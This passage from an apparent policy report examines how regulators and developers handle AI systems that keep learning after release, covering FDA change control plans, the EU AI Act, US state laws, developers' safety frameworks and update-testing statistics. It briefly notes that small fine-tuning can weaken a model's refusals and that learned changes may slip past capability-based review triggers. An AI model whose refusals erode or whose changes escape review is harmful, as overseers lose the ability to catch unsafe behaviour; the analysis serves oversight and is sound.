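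| Imaging system, sold with a drug, that highlights possible cancers | Retraining makes detection 20 per cent faster, with equivalent accuracy | Doctors use a different dose of the drug |

The amount of retraining does not determine which route applies. A maker could replace most of the weights in the intensive-care alarm under a plan. But the plan has to keep the device within its intended use, so giving the skin software to patients, a new group of users, would require new evidence even if its weights stayed the same.

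### Fibresolve's first planned update

Fibresolve, made by the California company IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs without a known cause. It gives doctors another indication of whether a patient has the disease before they consider invasive tests such as a surgical biopsy. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route in 2024, together with a change control plan.

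*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the one planned change behind version 2. Version 1 used only the scan. The plan allowed the company to add the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can forcefully breathe out after a full breath.

IMVARIA kept the original image network and built a second one that uses these three measurements as well as the scan. It trained the second network on the same development patients as version 1, 63 per cent of whom had the extra measurements, and then combined the two networks' outputs. If a patient's measurements are missing, the system uses version 1 alone.

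The company then ran both versions on data from the 300 patients in the study that had supported the original authorisation. It had not used any of their data in the training. Of the 300 patients, 83 had the disease and 217 had other lung diseases. Surgical tissue was available for 94.7 per cent of the 300.

Version 2 had to meet the same targets as version 1, which were sensitivity significantly above 30 per cent and specificity significantly above 80 per cent. It also had to be non-inferior to version 1. If s₁ and s₂ are the sensitivities of the two versions, this condition is

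L(s₂ − s₁) > −10 percentage points

where L is the lower end of the confidence interval for the difference. The same condition applied to specificity. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Patients | Sensitivity, version 1 | Sensitivity, version 2 | Specificity, version 1 | Specificity, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 41.0 | 44.6 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| 137 with thin-slice diagnostic scans | 55.0 | 57.5 | 82.5 | 84.5 |

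The 137 thin-slice scans are closest to the intended use, while the full set includes lower-quality scans. Across all 300 patients, the 95 per cent intervals for the change were −1.2 to +9.1 points in sensitivity and −0.5 to +3.7 points in specificity, so version 2 passed easily.

The improvement is uncertain. Version 2 found three more of the 83 patients with the disease and raised three fewer false alarms. The two versions gave different results for only ten patients, and the published figures imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11 per cent of the time. The researchers report a p-value of 1.00, but their test appears to compare how many patients each version flagged, which was 63 for both, and not how many it classified correctly. Each version detected only 11.8 per cent of cases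 among patients whose lung function was still good.

The non-inferiority margin of ten percentage points is also wide for a test with a sensitivity of 41 per cent, since a loss of ten points would equal almost a quarter of the cases that version 1 detected. Smaller losses could pass and add up over several updates, although the 30 per cent target limits the total loss.

Testing both versions on the same patients makes small differences easier to detect and costs much less than a new clinical study for every revision. But if a company tries many candidate versions on the same 300 patients, it may choose one that performs well on them by chance. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, who include IMVARIA staff, acknowledge that their study is not a new, independent validation.

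Fibresolve is good evidence that a maker can use a plan to improve a device without another application, but it is not an example of continual learning. IMVARIA's engineers designed version 2's network and trained it on data the company already had, so it learned nothing from the hospitals that used version 1.

### How many devices have plans

Most makers of AI devices have not used the procedure. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent, had a plan. Other counts cover different periods and devices.

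| Source | Devices counted | AI devices | With a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carvalho and colleagues | All AI devices to the end of 2024 | 1,016 | 15 (1.5%) |
| Dabek and colleagues | AI devices authorised 2023–2025 | 794 | 43 (5.4%) |
| Radiology preprint | Radiology AI devices to April 2026 | 870 | 34 (3.9%) |
| Innolitics | AI devices authorised April–June 2026 | 86 | 12 (14.0%) |

The last row comes from Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), a consultancy's count of authorisations that referred to a plan. It may use a looser definition than the other counts, and it covers only one quarter. Still, uptake appears to be rising from a very low level, as expected, since many older devices reached the market before FDA had finished its guidance.

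Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers. They found that makers with differing levels of experience had obtained plans, so inexperience is probably not the main obstacle. One likely reason for the low uptake is that a plan requires a maker to know its changes in advance. Innolitics also counted 12 devices that used a special 510(k), a simplified application for changes to a maker's own product. Some of those changes affected the outputs or the patient population, which a plan often could not cover. For an occasional change, a new application may also be less work than writing a plan.

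The public can see only part of most plans. In *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, Eglovitch (2026) gives the shares of plans for which Dabek and colleagues found each element in public documents:

| Element | Share of plans |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

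More than a quarter therefore lacked at least one element. Of the documents that described how the maker would notify users, 70 per cent specified labels or instructions and 33 per cent specified a notice within the product. A clinician who doesn't reread the instructions could easily miss a change described only there.

The 2026 preprint *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* scores the public documents for 34 AI radiology devices with such plans against eight criteria based on FDA's guidance. Scores ranged from zero to eight, with an average of five. In nine cases, FDA's database did not match the device's own summary. The preprint also reports that 91.2 per cent of radiology devices with plans used AI, but the correct figure is 91.9 per cent (34 of 37). Readers could mistake this figure for the share of radiology devices that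 have plans.

The preprint's most important finding for continual learning is that none of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or a level of decline that would trigger retraining. The confidential plans may contain both, but a hospital could not find out from the published record when its device would next change or how far performance would have to fall first.

### Whether FDA has authorised an adaptive device

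In November 2024, Jessica Paulsen told FDA's advisers that the agency had not authorised any adaptive AI device. FDA does not appear to have confirmed or corrected this since, so there is only indirect evidence about whether it is still true.

The evidence suggests that, as of early October 2026, FDA had still not authorised an adaptive device, meaning one that keeps learning after release. The Congressional Research Service's June 2026 overview mentions no adaptive device among the roughly 1,450 that FDA had authorised. Two months later, FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which produce new text or images. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper treats learning after release as a complication that monitoring may need to address. FDA would probably have discussed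 it differently if it had already authorised a device that learns this way. An industry consultant quoted by Medical Device Network also says that FDA expects makers to lock an algorithm after testing, though the article's date is uncertain.

The one apparent counterexample is Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026), which seems to refer to a GE HealthCare product that received 510(k) clearance in August. But in its summary, the site describes letting medical AI evolve without restarting the approval process. That would also describe a locked device with a change control plan, so the headline alone is not good evidence that the product learns from its use.

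The FDA has therefore probably still not authorised an adaptive device, but this is uncertain because the public record is incomplete. Some plans' public summaries omit how the maker will carry out its changes, and one of those plans could be for automatic updates.

### A route that no adaptive device seems to have used

The law and the guidance allow a device to learn automatically, but all the changes whose details are public are made by people. Makers may not yet have shown that automatic learning is worth its risks, in which case the procedure is working as intended. Or the requirements may be ones that a continually learning device cannot realistically meet. It is hard to tell which is right, because nobody outside FDA knows how many makers have proposed automatic updates and failed. A maker might also withdraw such a plan during the review and receive authorisation for a locked device,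 leaving no public sign of the original plan.

The requirements suit some kinds of learning better than others. Cursor already tests each version of Composer before release, much as a device maker might under a plan for automatic, global updates. A maker could follow this pattern if it could automate data collection, labelling and testing. The device could then learn from its use, but FDA would be authorising a series of tested checkpoints, not a system free to change between tests.

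The difficulty of getting correct diagnoses quickly enough is a serious obstacle. The mole tool receives a confirmed diagnosis only if someone removes the mole. If the tool gives a melanoma a low score and the dermatologist decides against a biopsy, the case may enter the training data as harmless, or not at all. Repeated automatic retraining could then reinforce the tool's mistakes, and tests on the same kind of data would fail to detect the problem.

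The intensive-care alarm has a similar weakness, even though its predictions can be checked within hours. If nurses respond quickly and stabilise a patient, the alarm may look false in the record. An alarm that retrained itself on those records to reduce false alarms could learn to stay silent for the patients it helped most. In each case, someone has to examine how the data were produced, because a test of accuracy alone does not check this.

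Testing local updates also requires many more patients. The Fibresolve test included 83 people with the disease, and its interval for the change in sensitivity was still about ten percentage points wide. A clinic that finds ten melanomas a month would need more than eight months to collect that many test cases, even if it used none for training. In that time, a copy that changed daily would change about 250 times. The manufacturer could pool results from many clinics, but only if the copies were similar enough for the pooled result to apply to each one.

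The most realistic first adaptive device is therefore one with a narrow output, the same updates for every copy, and correct answers obtained independently of its advice. Its maker could first automate retraining while people still decide whether to release each version. If those decisions nearly always agreed with the automatic tests over many updates, the maker would have evidence for a plan that doesn't require human approval of each release.

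Experience with change control plans supports this kind of staged updating much better than it supports open-ended learning. Regulators have learned how to approve a list of changes in advance and tie each change to a test, but they appear to have no experience of what happens when an authorised device changes through use for months.

Language models make the problem harder because a device maker may not control updates to the model it builds on. In an August 2026 paper, FDA asks how device makers could detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. FDA's existing guidance on plans for future changes covers generative AI but gives no specific advice on it. As of June 2026, FDA does not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI.

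The paper also considers assessing generative devices partly as medicine assesses clinicians, by testing their knowledge and then confirming their performance in realistic cases. This resembles the licensing approach to general assistants. The agency's reason, quoted by Eglovitch (2026) in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, is that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual representative testing. But benchmarks measure performance at one point in time, as Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target*, so they have the same limitation as the original authorisation if the device keeps learning.

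Lenz also finds a problem in the quality rules for device makers, which require new testing when a design changes after release. A generative device might change continuously or get worse without any distinct change to trigger that testing. The decision path for a planned change has the same weakness, because it starts with a change that the maker can identify and compare with a list. Lenz thinks that change control plans could still help, but that the quality rules may also need updating.

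FDA is asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if makers monitored their devices more closely afterwards. The agency has accepted this trade-off in principle for other devices, but Lenz says it has been reluctant to make it in practice. She also thinks stronger controls after release may require new legal powers. Comments are due by 19 October 2026, and Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. If FDA accepts the trade-off, the safety of a learning device will depend heavily on monitoring and on clear thresholds for intervention. None of the public summaries reviewed in the radiology preprint included such thresholds.

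## Deciding when a changed system must be assessed again under AI laws

The FDA's change plans cover only medical devices. A recruitment tool or a chatbot that learns from its users falls under more general AI laws, which need their own rule for when a system has changed so much that its earlier assessment no longer applies. Most of these laws assume that a developer assesses one version, releases it, and later makes another, which makes them hard to apply to a system that changes a little every day.

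### When the EU treats a changed system as new

The EU AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their purpose, such as recruitment, education or law enforcement. Others are products, or safety components of products, that already need an independent assessment under EU safety law. Many AI medical devices are high-risk for this reason.

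Before release, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. For most uses in Annex III, the provider (the company that sells the system under its own name) does the assessment itself. For a device like the mole tool, the assessment would normally involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to do assessments.

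Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after such a change, even if only the current customer will keep using the system.

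Daniel Schnurr applies this definition to an invented recruitment tool in CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank. The tool ranks applicants for entry-level jobs in shops. If the employer also uses it to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the changes are probably a substantial modification. Other cases are harder to classify:

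- The employer uses the tool for all its vacancies.
- The employer retrains it regularly on the latest twelve months of applications.
- The employer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist.
- The vendor replaces the language model inside it.

Any of these could change which applicants reach an interview, and the new scoring weights would do so without any change to the code or training data. The Act gives no figure for how large the effect has to be. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* calls the definition vague and says this leaves businesses uncertain.

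The Act's explanatory text adds to the uncertainty. Under Article 3(23), a change counts if compliance "is affected", but the European Commission's *Recital 128* page refers to a change that "may affect" compliance. A cautious provider would follow the recital and reassess the system whenever a change creates a serious risk of non-compliance. Another could point out that recitals help interpret the articles but don't override them.

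A new assessment may take less work than the original, because the EU's general guide to product rules, which CERRE describes, does not require a company to repeat tests on aspects that the modification left unaffected. If the recruitment tool's vendor changed only the ranking model, for example, it could probably reuse its earlier test results for the login system.

### The exception for systems that go on learning

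Article 43(4) makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial assessment, and included them in the technical documentation. The article, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, refers to a part of Annex IV that calls for a detailed description of these changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

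This resembles an FDA change plan, but for most Annex III systems no outside body has to approve the list of changes. The vendor of the recruitment tool assesses its own system and decides which future changes to include. CERRE notes that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the scope of the initial assessment. A broad scope lets a system learn more without a new assessment, but the changes must still stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

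It is unclear how specific the description must be. A provider might write only that the tool "will adapt to feedback from recruiters", which describes a way of learning but hardly limits the result. A more specific description would state how often the tool retrains, on what data, and how much its accuracy and its treatment of different groups may change. The Act's wording supports the more specific version, because the provider must determine in advance the changes to both the system and its performance.

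Article 15 also sets duties that apply whether or not a change is substantial. A high-risk system must perform consistently and with appropriate accuracy throughout its life. If it continues to learn, the provider must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs, and must mitigate any such feedback loops that remain.

The recruitment tool could create such a loop if it learned from the performance reviews of the people hired. It would get no data on how the applicants it ranked low would have performed, just as the mole tool gets no results for moles that nobody removes. Even if the provider had planned every round of retraining and so avoided a new assessment, it would still have to deal with this loop. For instance, it could have people review a random sample of low-ranked applicants without seeing the scores.

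### When the rules apply, and to which systems

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the EU's high-risk requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices. The amendment left Articles 3(23) and 43(4) unchanged.

Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act's high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their designs change significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs don't change. The European Parliament and Council explain that the exemption covers a whole type and model of system once the provider has lawfully sold or put into service one unit, as long as the design stays the same.

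This could matter a great deal for a system that learns. Suppose a company starts selling the recruitment tool in November 2027 and the tool retrains itself every week. After a year, its weights may be very different, but the company could argue that the design is the same because the learning method has not changed. An authority could reply that the weights are part of the design because they determine how the tool ranks people. The amendment does not settle this, and "significant changes in their designs" is a different test from "substantial modification".

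*Article 96*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, and *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* includes them in the Commission's programme for 2026. They do not appear to have come out by early October 2026. The draft guidance published in May covers only which systems are high-risk (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). Companies are therefore designing systems for 2027 and 2028 without official examples of which updates need a new assessment.

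### What remains unclear for medical devices

The maker of a medical device that keeps learning has to follow both EU device law and the AI Act. Device law has its own rules on significant changes to software, so the maker may have to assess the same update under two differently worded tests. The 2026 amendment moved machinery mostly out of the AI Act and into machinery safety law, but medical devices stayed under both laws.

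The amendment may still reduce the overlap. It allows the Commission to limit some of the Act's duties for products whose own safety law protects people equally well, and the Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The duties it may limit include those in Article 15 but not those in Article 43. Makers of learning devices therefore do not yet know whether Article 15's rule on feedback loops will fully apply to them. The European Parliament and Council also require guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how companies can meet the Act and product-safety law together.

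Updating one device can also affect others that a hospital has connected to it. In an example from CERRE, one system estimates each patient's risk before an operation. A second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first system retrains it on data from newer patients, following a plan declared in advance, and its estimates become more accurate for elderly people. This update is probably not a substantial modification. But the other two systems now receive estimates with a different distribution from those used in their tests, and the ward alarm may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

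Suppose the alarm monitors patients more closely when their risk score is above 20. If the retrained system gives a score of 18 to patients who used to receive 22, the alarm will start to treat them as low-risk. Each maker could truthfully report that its product complied with its plan, and the Act does not make clear which maker, if any, must assess the combination.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) recommends that when a medical system relies on another company's general-purpose model, buyers require the model's documentation in the contract. Documentation helps the device maker understand the model but would not keep an unplanned change out of the device, so the contract also needs to stop or delay updates until the maker has tested them.

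### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models and, for the most powerful models, assess and reduce systemic risks. General-purpose models do not need the kind of approval before release that medical devices do. The Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

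Without an initial conformity assessment, a changed model has no assessed version to be compared with. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act also does not specify which modifications create a new model or who is responsible for it. The Commission tried to fill these gaps with guidelines in July 2025.

The guidelines treat further development by the original provider as part of the life of the same model, so its updates do not create new models. The position is different for a company that modifies a model made by someone else. Such a company becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the Commission assumes a significant change when

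C_mod > C_orig / 3

where C_mod is the computing power used to train the modification and C_orig is the computing power used to train the original model. Both are measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. A company that doesn't know C_orig and cannot estimate it uses a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the model has systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ if it does not. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the threshold as an indicative criterion, which suggests that a smaller modification could still count if its effects were large enough.

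For updates by the original developer, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more important. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk, signatories agree to give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why each model's risks are acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation, for example a material change in the model's capabilities through further training or access to new tools.

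If the company deliberately changes a model and the change undermines the explanation, it must complete a full risk assessment before making the changed model available. Signatories also run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, which can be based on time or computing power. For their most capable models, they update the report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or another exception applies.

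The code fits continual learning better than a rule about new models would, because it compares the current model with the company's stated reasons for thinking it was safe. But it is unclear whether automatic learning counts as a deliberate change, because the company chose to turn the learning on but did not choose each resulting change. If the advance assessment covers only changes that engineers make by hand, a harmful learned change could reach users before the company updates its report.

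A general-purpose assistant can also become high-risk because of how people use it. A company that repurposes an ordinary assistant to filter job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. CERRE considers a less obvious case, in which HR staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs and some start using it to compare candidates. If the assistant learned from this work, it could become better at ranking applicants without anyone deciding to make it a recruitment tool. CERRE thinks Article 25 is poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

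### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one.

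SB 53 sets no numerical threshold for when a model counts as substantially modified. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a model has changed enough to require a new transparency report. This makes each large company's criteria public, but companies can choose very different ones. The law does not require approval before release, so a transparency report is a much lighter duty than a conformity assessment.

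New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it appears to closely follow California's law in how it defines a frontier model and treats substantially modified versions. Both laws mainly concern the company that trained the model. A business that makes a small adjustment to someone else's frontier model would not normally become a frontier developer, because it has not itself used enough computing power.

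### What triggers a new evaluation in developers' frameworks

Leading developers' published frameworks have moved away from numerical triggers. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment of a model that was notably more capable than the last one assessed. The trigger was either a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Since its rewrite in February 2026, the policy has relied on risk reports every three to six months, with further analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model.

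In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 framework instead calls for another risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every new frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers incremental updates with unexpectedly large capability gains, and changes in how OpenAI offers a model if they make earlier reports inapplicable.

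A company needs some evidence to tell whether an update's increase in capability is unexpected or material, so in practice these triggers depend on a less demanding test that the company runs first. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's triggers also focus on capability, so they might not apply to an update that weakened refusals without making the model more capable.

### Forty small updates

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and releases it in the EU and the United States. It then updates the model weekly for forty weeks, using 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP each time, or 1 per cent of the original computing power. Together the updates use 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 40 per cent of the original. If regulators add the updates together, the total passes one third of the original at the thirty-fourth update, but if they consider each update separately, every one is far below one third.

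| Rule | Does it add the updates together? | Does it apply to the original developer? |
|---|---|---|
| EU substantial modification | Unclear; computing power is not the test | Yes, if it provides the high-risk system |
| EU one-third threshold | Unclear | No, only to a company that modifies another's model |
| EU Code of Practice | In effect, because it compares the model with the last report | Yes, if it has signed |
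| California's SB 53 | Yes for the 10²⁶ threshold; the developer's own test decides what is substantial | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Apparently the same as California | Yes |
| Anthropic's policy | In effect, through regular risk reports | Yes |
| OpenAI's framework | No explicit rule | Yes |
| Google DeepMind's framework | No explicit rule | Yes |

The one-third threshold never applies to the original developer's updates, however large their total, because the developer is already responsible for the model. The developer would have to rely on the code to decide when to assess the model again, and the regular reports would normally cover the accumulated change.

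If another company makes the updates, the threshold could make that company a provider. The criterion refers to the computing power used for "the modification", which most naturally means one change. But that reading would let a company avoid the duty by splitting a large modification into forty parts, which is a good reason for the Commission to add them together. The threshold also depends on whether the company can estimate the computing power used for the original model. If it cannot, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which two updates together would exceed.

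Under the American laws, updates matter most when a model starts just below the threshold. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations is not a frontier model in California. If its developer adds 1 per cent of that original amount each week, it becomes one at the twenty-sixth update. The EU similarly adds up computing power to decide when a model is presumed to have systemic risk, with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Lawmakers therefore count small amounts of training together when deciding which models to regulate, but they have not clearly done the same when deciding whether a regulated model has changed enough to need another assessment.

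In a high-risk system, the effect of the updates matters more than their size. Suppose the recruitment tool shortlists 30 per cent of qualified men and 29 per cent of qualified women at its initial assessment. Forty updates then each widen the gap by 0.2 percentage points, bringing it to nine points. If the provider's plan allows a total gap of up to three points, the tool exceeds that limit at the eleventh update, but it would never exceed the limit in a plan that only restricted the change from each update to half a point.

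Article 3(23) refers to the initial conformity assessment, which supports comparing the tool with the version the provider originally assessed. But the definition also refers to "a change", so a provider could argue that no single update affected compliance. CERRE suggests that the AI Office could require a periodic check on whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification, but only as an option for the Office to weigh against the cost to companies.

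Computing power is a poor measure of how much a system's behaviour has changed. The harmless training that weakened refusals in the experiments by Bach and colleagues used a tiny fraction of the models' original computing power. An agent that learns through text memory uses no training compute, so it could store bad lessons for years without getting any closer to the one-third threshold. The EU's definition of a substantial modification is better here because it covers changes to the whole system, not only to the weights.

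### Whether the law should keep relying on versions

Under rules based on versions, a company knows what it has to assess and when. An authority can compare the version on sale with the one in the documentation, and a court can decide whether the company met its obligations. But if the company had to assess every small change, it might delay useful corrections. For example, if it made forty updates over forty weeks and each full assessment took two weeks, assessing them one after another would take eighty weeks.

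CERRE similarly argues that routine updates should normally stay outside the rules on substantial modification, because companies may otherwise avoid improving their systems. Companies that sell AI would benefit from this approach. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that supported or contributed to the paper's series. CERRE states that its research is independent and that they are not responsible for the content. The argument is still reasonable, especially when an update fixes a safety problem.

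The objection is that continuous learning doesn't divide naturally into versions. A company cannot assess a new version after every change to the weights, but if no change creates a new version, the system can become arbitrarily different from the one the company assessed. A company can create distinct versions by collecting changes and releasing them as checkpoints, as Cursor does with Composer, but about one checkpoint every five hours is still more than 1,700 a year. The company could test each one quickly but could hardly assess them all fully.

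It is harder to identify when a new version begins if a company tests updates on live users. For example, the company might send a small share of its customers to an updated model and compare the results. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE notes that an authority could treat the same trial as research on a new version or as the release of a modified system. A system that learns from every customer may have no separate trial.

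Version-based rules can still work for a product with one shared model if the company uses quick tests to compare each checkpoint with the last fully assessed version. The model would need another full assessment when the accumulated change in its behaviour passes a set limit, or after a fixed time if it does not. The time limit is useful because the quick tests may miss a gradual change, and the behaviour limit is necessary because a system can change abruptly between scheduled assessments. The company could still release most small updates quickly.

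Deciding when a system must be assessed again is much harder if its copies learn separately. Ten thousand copies can stay within a limit on average while a few move far outside it, and none of these laws specifies how many copies a company must examine. Article 43(4) allows a provider to plan for such learning, but the plan gives little protection unless its limits apply to every copy and someone can measure whether each copy stays within them.

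## Checking each update after release

A company that makes small updates between full assessments needs a routine for deciding which to release and when to withdraw one. The routine is simplest when all users share one model. Suppose the maker of the mole tool retrains it every month on new biopsy results from all its clinics.

### From new data to a released version

The maker first logs the photographs and biopsy results used in the update, the training settings, and the version it started from. In an article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Fazl Barez proposes that regulators require such logs. When a learning system causes harm, it is hard to tell whether the original training, the later learning or both were responsible. A log also lets the maker find every update that used a faulty batch of data.

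After retraining, the maker switches off learning in the candidate version and tests it on patients whose photographs were not in the training data. The maker compares the results with those of a fixed reference, normally the version the regulator reviewed, and repeats the comparison for groups such as patients with dark skin.

If the candidate passes, the maker sends it to a few clinics while the others keep the old version. This trial can reveal problems that the test photographs do not contain, but it is weak evidence about rare failures. If a version fails dangerously once in 10,000 uses on average, there is only about a 10 per cent chance that such a failure will occur in the first 1,000.

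After the full release, the maker keeps monitoring the tool. Biopsy results take time, so it also watches figures that are available immediately, such as the share of moles the tool flags. If that share drops from 27 to 17 per cent in a week, either the tool or the patients have changed. The maker should decide before the release how large a change will make it pause learning or restore an earlier checkpoint, because a company that has just announced an improvement will be tempted to explain away a bad week.

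### How small losses add up

An update can pass its test and still be slightly worse than the version it replaces, because tests usually allow a small loss. Suppose the maker accepts any candidate whose sensitivity is at most 2 percentage points below that of the version in use. If s₀ is the original sensitivity and δ is the allowed loss, then after n updates the rule guarantees only that

sₙ ≥ s₀ − nδ

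If a melanoma-detection tool starts with a sensitivity (s₀) of 90 per cent, and each update may lose up to 2 percentage points (δ) relative to the previous version, ten updates can reduce sensitivity to 70 per cent. The tool would then miss 30 of every 100 melanomas instead of 10, even though every version passed. If the maker compares each update with the original version instead, sensitivity after n updates (sₙ) is at least s₀ − δ, or 88 per cent, however many updates there are. Both limits assume that the maker measures sensitivity exactly, which no test with a limited number of patients can do.

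Medical statisticians call this gradual loss bio-creep. They know it from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) examined whether bio-creep would also affect medical software under the change plans that FDA was then proposing. They think software is at greater risk than drugs because companies can change it quickly and easily.

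In their study, an update is acceptable if no measure of performance falls by more than a set margin and at least one measure improves. Requiring an improvement does not prevent bio-creep. In the first simulation, each new version was 2.5 points worse on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two alternating. Every decline was within the 5-point margin, but both measures were 1.25 points lower after two updates and 6.25 points lower after ten.

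Feng and colleagues compared six policies for approving updates. One releases every update and another releases none, so neither involves testing. Two others compare each update with a single earlier version, which is the original in one policy and the version in use in the other. The last two compare each update with every version approved so far and limit the rate of bad approvals. Of these two, only the more flexible one permits more testing after the product has clearly improved.

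The table shows sensitivity in per cent, averaged over 50 runs. The first two columns of results give the sensitivity of the last approved version, and the third gives the average over the whole run.

| Policy | Updates keep getting worse | Updates improve, then alternately worsen and improve | Retraining on more and more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release nothing | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 |
| Release everything | No better than chance | 71.1 | 92.2 |
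| Compare with the version in use | 71.5 | 80.1 | 84.0 |
| Compare with the original | 77.9 | 74.9 | 84.5 |
| Compare with all approved versions, strict | 77.8 | 79.9 | 82.5 |
| Compare with all approved versions, flexible | 77.7 | 79.9 | 82.5 |

When updates kept getting worse, comparing each one with the version in use let sensitivity fall by about seven points and specificity by a similar amount. Comparing them with the original prevented nearly all of this loss. But when the product first improved and then fluctuated, comparison with the original let it lose much of what it had gained, because a version could be well below the best one and still beat the original. For example, if the mole tool's sensitivity had risen to 96 per cent and dermatologists had come to rely on that, a maker who compared updates only with the original could still release a version with 89 per cent. The maker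 should also compare updates with the best approved version.

In the last column, the developer simply retrained its model on more data. Most updates were improvements, and releasing all of them gave the best average. Every policy that allowed updates ended at about 95 per cent, but the more cautious ones took longer to get there. When a maker delays a good update, patients go without its benefits in the meantime, but the maker can't know beforehand which of these situations it is in.

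The strict policy limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 within any 15 consecutive time steps. Each test uses part of this error budget, and that part becomes available again once the test is old enough. If the limit applied to the product's whole life, the budget would run out and hardly any update could pass. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest that human experts carry out a full analysis every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

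These results come from simulations in which the patients mostly stayed the same. In one exception, the ranking of the versions kept changing over time, so a bad update could look good when tested. The strict policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for releasing no updates. This is a serious limitation for continual learning, since one reason to let a system learn is that conditions change. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), addresses this problem and confirms that the earlier protection holds only if the data come from the same distribution throughout.

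### Testing again and again on the same patients

Collecting a new set of test patients for every update would be expensive, so makers are tempted to reuse one set. IMVARIA, for example, tested the second version of Fibresolve on the 300 patients from its original study. Reusing a set once does little harm, but reuse becomes a problem when a developer uses the result of one test to design the next candidate.

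Suppose that, by coincidence, the melanoma photographs in the mole tool's test set have slightly yellower light than the others. A candidate that gives weight to yellow light passes. The developer takes this as a sign of progress and makes the next candidate rely more on yellow light, which raises the score again. The tool has become worse for patients outside the test set, even though nobody has cheated.

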